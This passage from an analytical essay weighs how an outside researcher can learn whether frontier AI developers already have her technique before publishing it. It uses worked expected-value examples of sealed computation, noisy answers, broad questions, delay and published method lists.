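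Unlike a human contact, a sealed machine could combine the records of several rivals. In the example with developers X and Y, publishing was certain to be worthwhile only if both had the technique. A joint program could return either "both have it" or "not both". That result is worth 0.8 to the outsider, as much as honest answers from each company in turn, and "not both" doesn't reveal which company lacks the technique.

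### What the answer itself gives away

Such a system can leak information in two ways. Someone can read data during the computation that should have stayed in the machine, or the output can reveal information. Better hardware reduces the first kind of leak. In the single-actor example, a perfect answer was worth 1.2 and the expected loss from a leak was 4p, where p is the chance of a leak. Cutting p from 20% to 1% would raise the value of asking from 0.4 to 1.16.

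No hardware can stop the output from leaking, because the output is the information she asked for. If the machine reports that Google already uses her technique, she has learned one of Google's secrets, even if the machine fully protected Google's code. Even one bit can be valuable. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

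A developer could ask the program to add noise, so that nobody could be sure of any particular answer. Suppose the program tosses a coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it tosses again and says "yes" or "no" at random. The reply is then true 75% of the time. If the outsider starts with a probability of 0.6 that the frontier has her technique, a "yes" raises it to

0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.82

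which is barely above her threshold of 0.8. Publishing is worth 2 if the frontier has the technique and −8 if it doesn't, so asking is worth

0.6 × 0.75 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.1

compared with 1.2 for an answer that is always true.

| How often the reply is true | Probability after a "yes" | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
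| 75% | 0.82 | 0.1 |

She would ignore a reply that was less than about 73% accurate. The noise removes most of the reply's value to her before it gives the developer much protection. A "yes" is useful to her only if it makes her at least 80% sure, and a competitor who started from the same estimate and heard the reply would be just as sure. She could also undo the noise by repeating her question. Two independent "yes" replies would make her 93% sure, so the program would have to recognise a reworded question and give the same reply again.

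Noise harms her less if its only effect is to turn half of the true "yes" replies into "no". Asking is then worth 0.6, the same as when the developer falsely said "new" half the time. But a "yes" reply then leaves the developer no deniability.

### Cheaper options

The outsider could ask about a broad class of techniques instead of her own. A Google engineer who hears "have you tried replacing most of your attention layers?" learns much less than one who hears a description of H3. But many companies that lack her technique will have tried something in the same class. Suppose that every developer with the technique says "yes" to the broad question, and that half of those without it do too. A "yes" then raises her probability that the developer has it from 0.6 to only 0.75, so she withholds her result whichever answer she gets. If only 30% of those without it say "yes", the probability rises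 to 0.83 and asking is worth 0.24. So she should choose the narrowest class she can name without hinting at the solution.

She could also delay publication, which requires no one's cooperation and reveals nothing if she hasn't mentioned the result. Developers may find the technique in the meantime. Suppose that, if the frontier lacks it, there is a 25% chance that developers will find it in any six months. The probability that the frontier has it then rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after six months, 0.78 after a year and 0.83 after eighteen months. By then, publishing is worth about 0.3, even though she has asked nobody.

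That calculation assumes the safety benefit doesn't shrink while she waits. If it falls from 3 to 2.5, her threshold rises to 0.85 and eighteen months is no longer enough. Delay therefore suits obvious ideas, which developers will probably find soon, and results whose safety benefit isn't urgent. She also risks losing credit to someone who publishes first. She can post a digital fingerprint of her manuscript, which doesn't reveal the text but lets her prove later that she had it at the time, though a hiring committee may give that little weight.

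Finally, developers could publish lists of methods that they don't mind seeing in print. Outsiders could consult a list without disclosing their own ideas or revealing that they had anything to publish. But a company might list a method because it lacks the method and wants to read about it. A list of methods that the company has already used in large training runs would be more useful to outsiders, and if every frontier developer published one, outsiders could look for methods that appear on all of them.

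No frontier developer appears to publish such a list, although OpenAI's description of its gpt-oss models came close for a few published techniques. Most entries on a voluntary list would probably be in the literature already, because companies would leave out the methods that give them an advantage. A company with rules like Conjecture's would leave out even published methods for faster training. If a technique isn't on the list, an outsider can't tell whether the developer lacks it or is keeping it secret.
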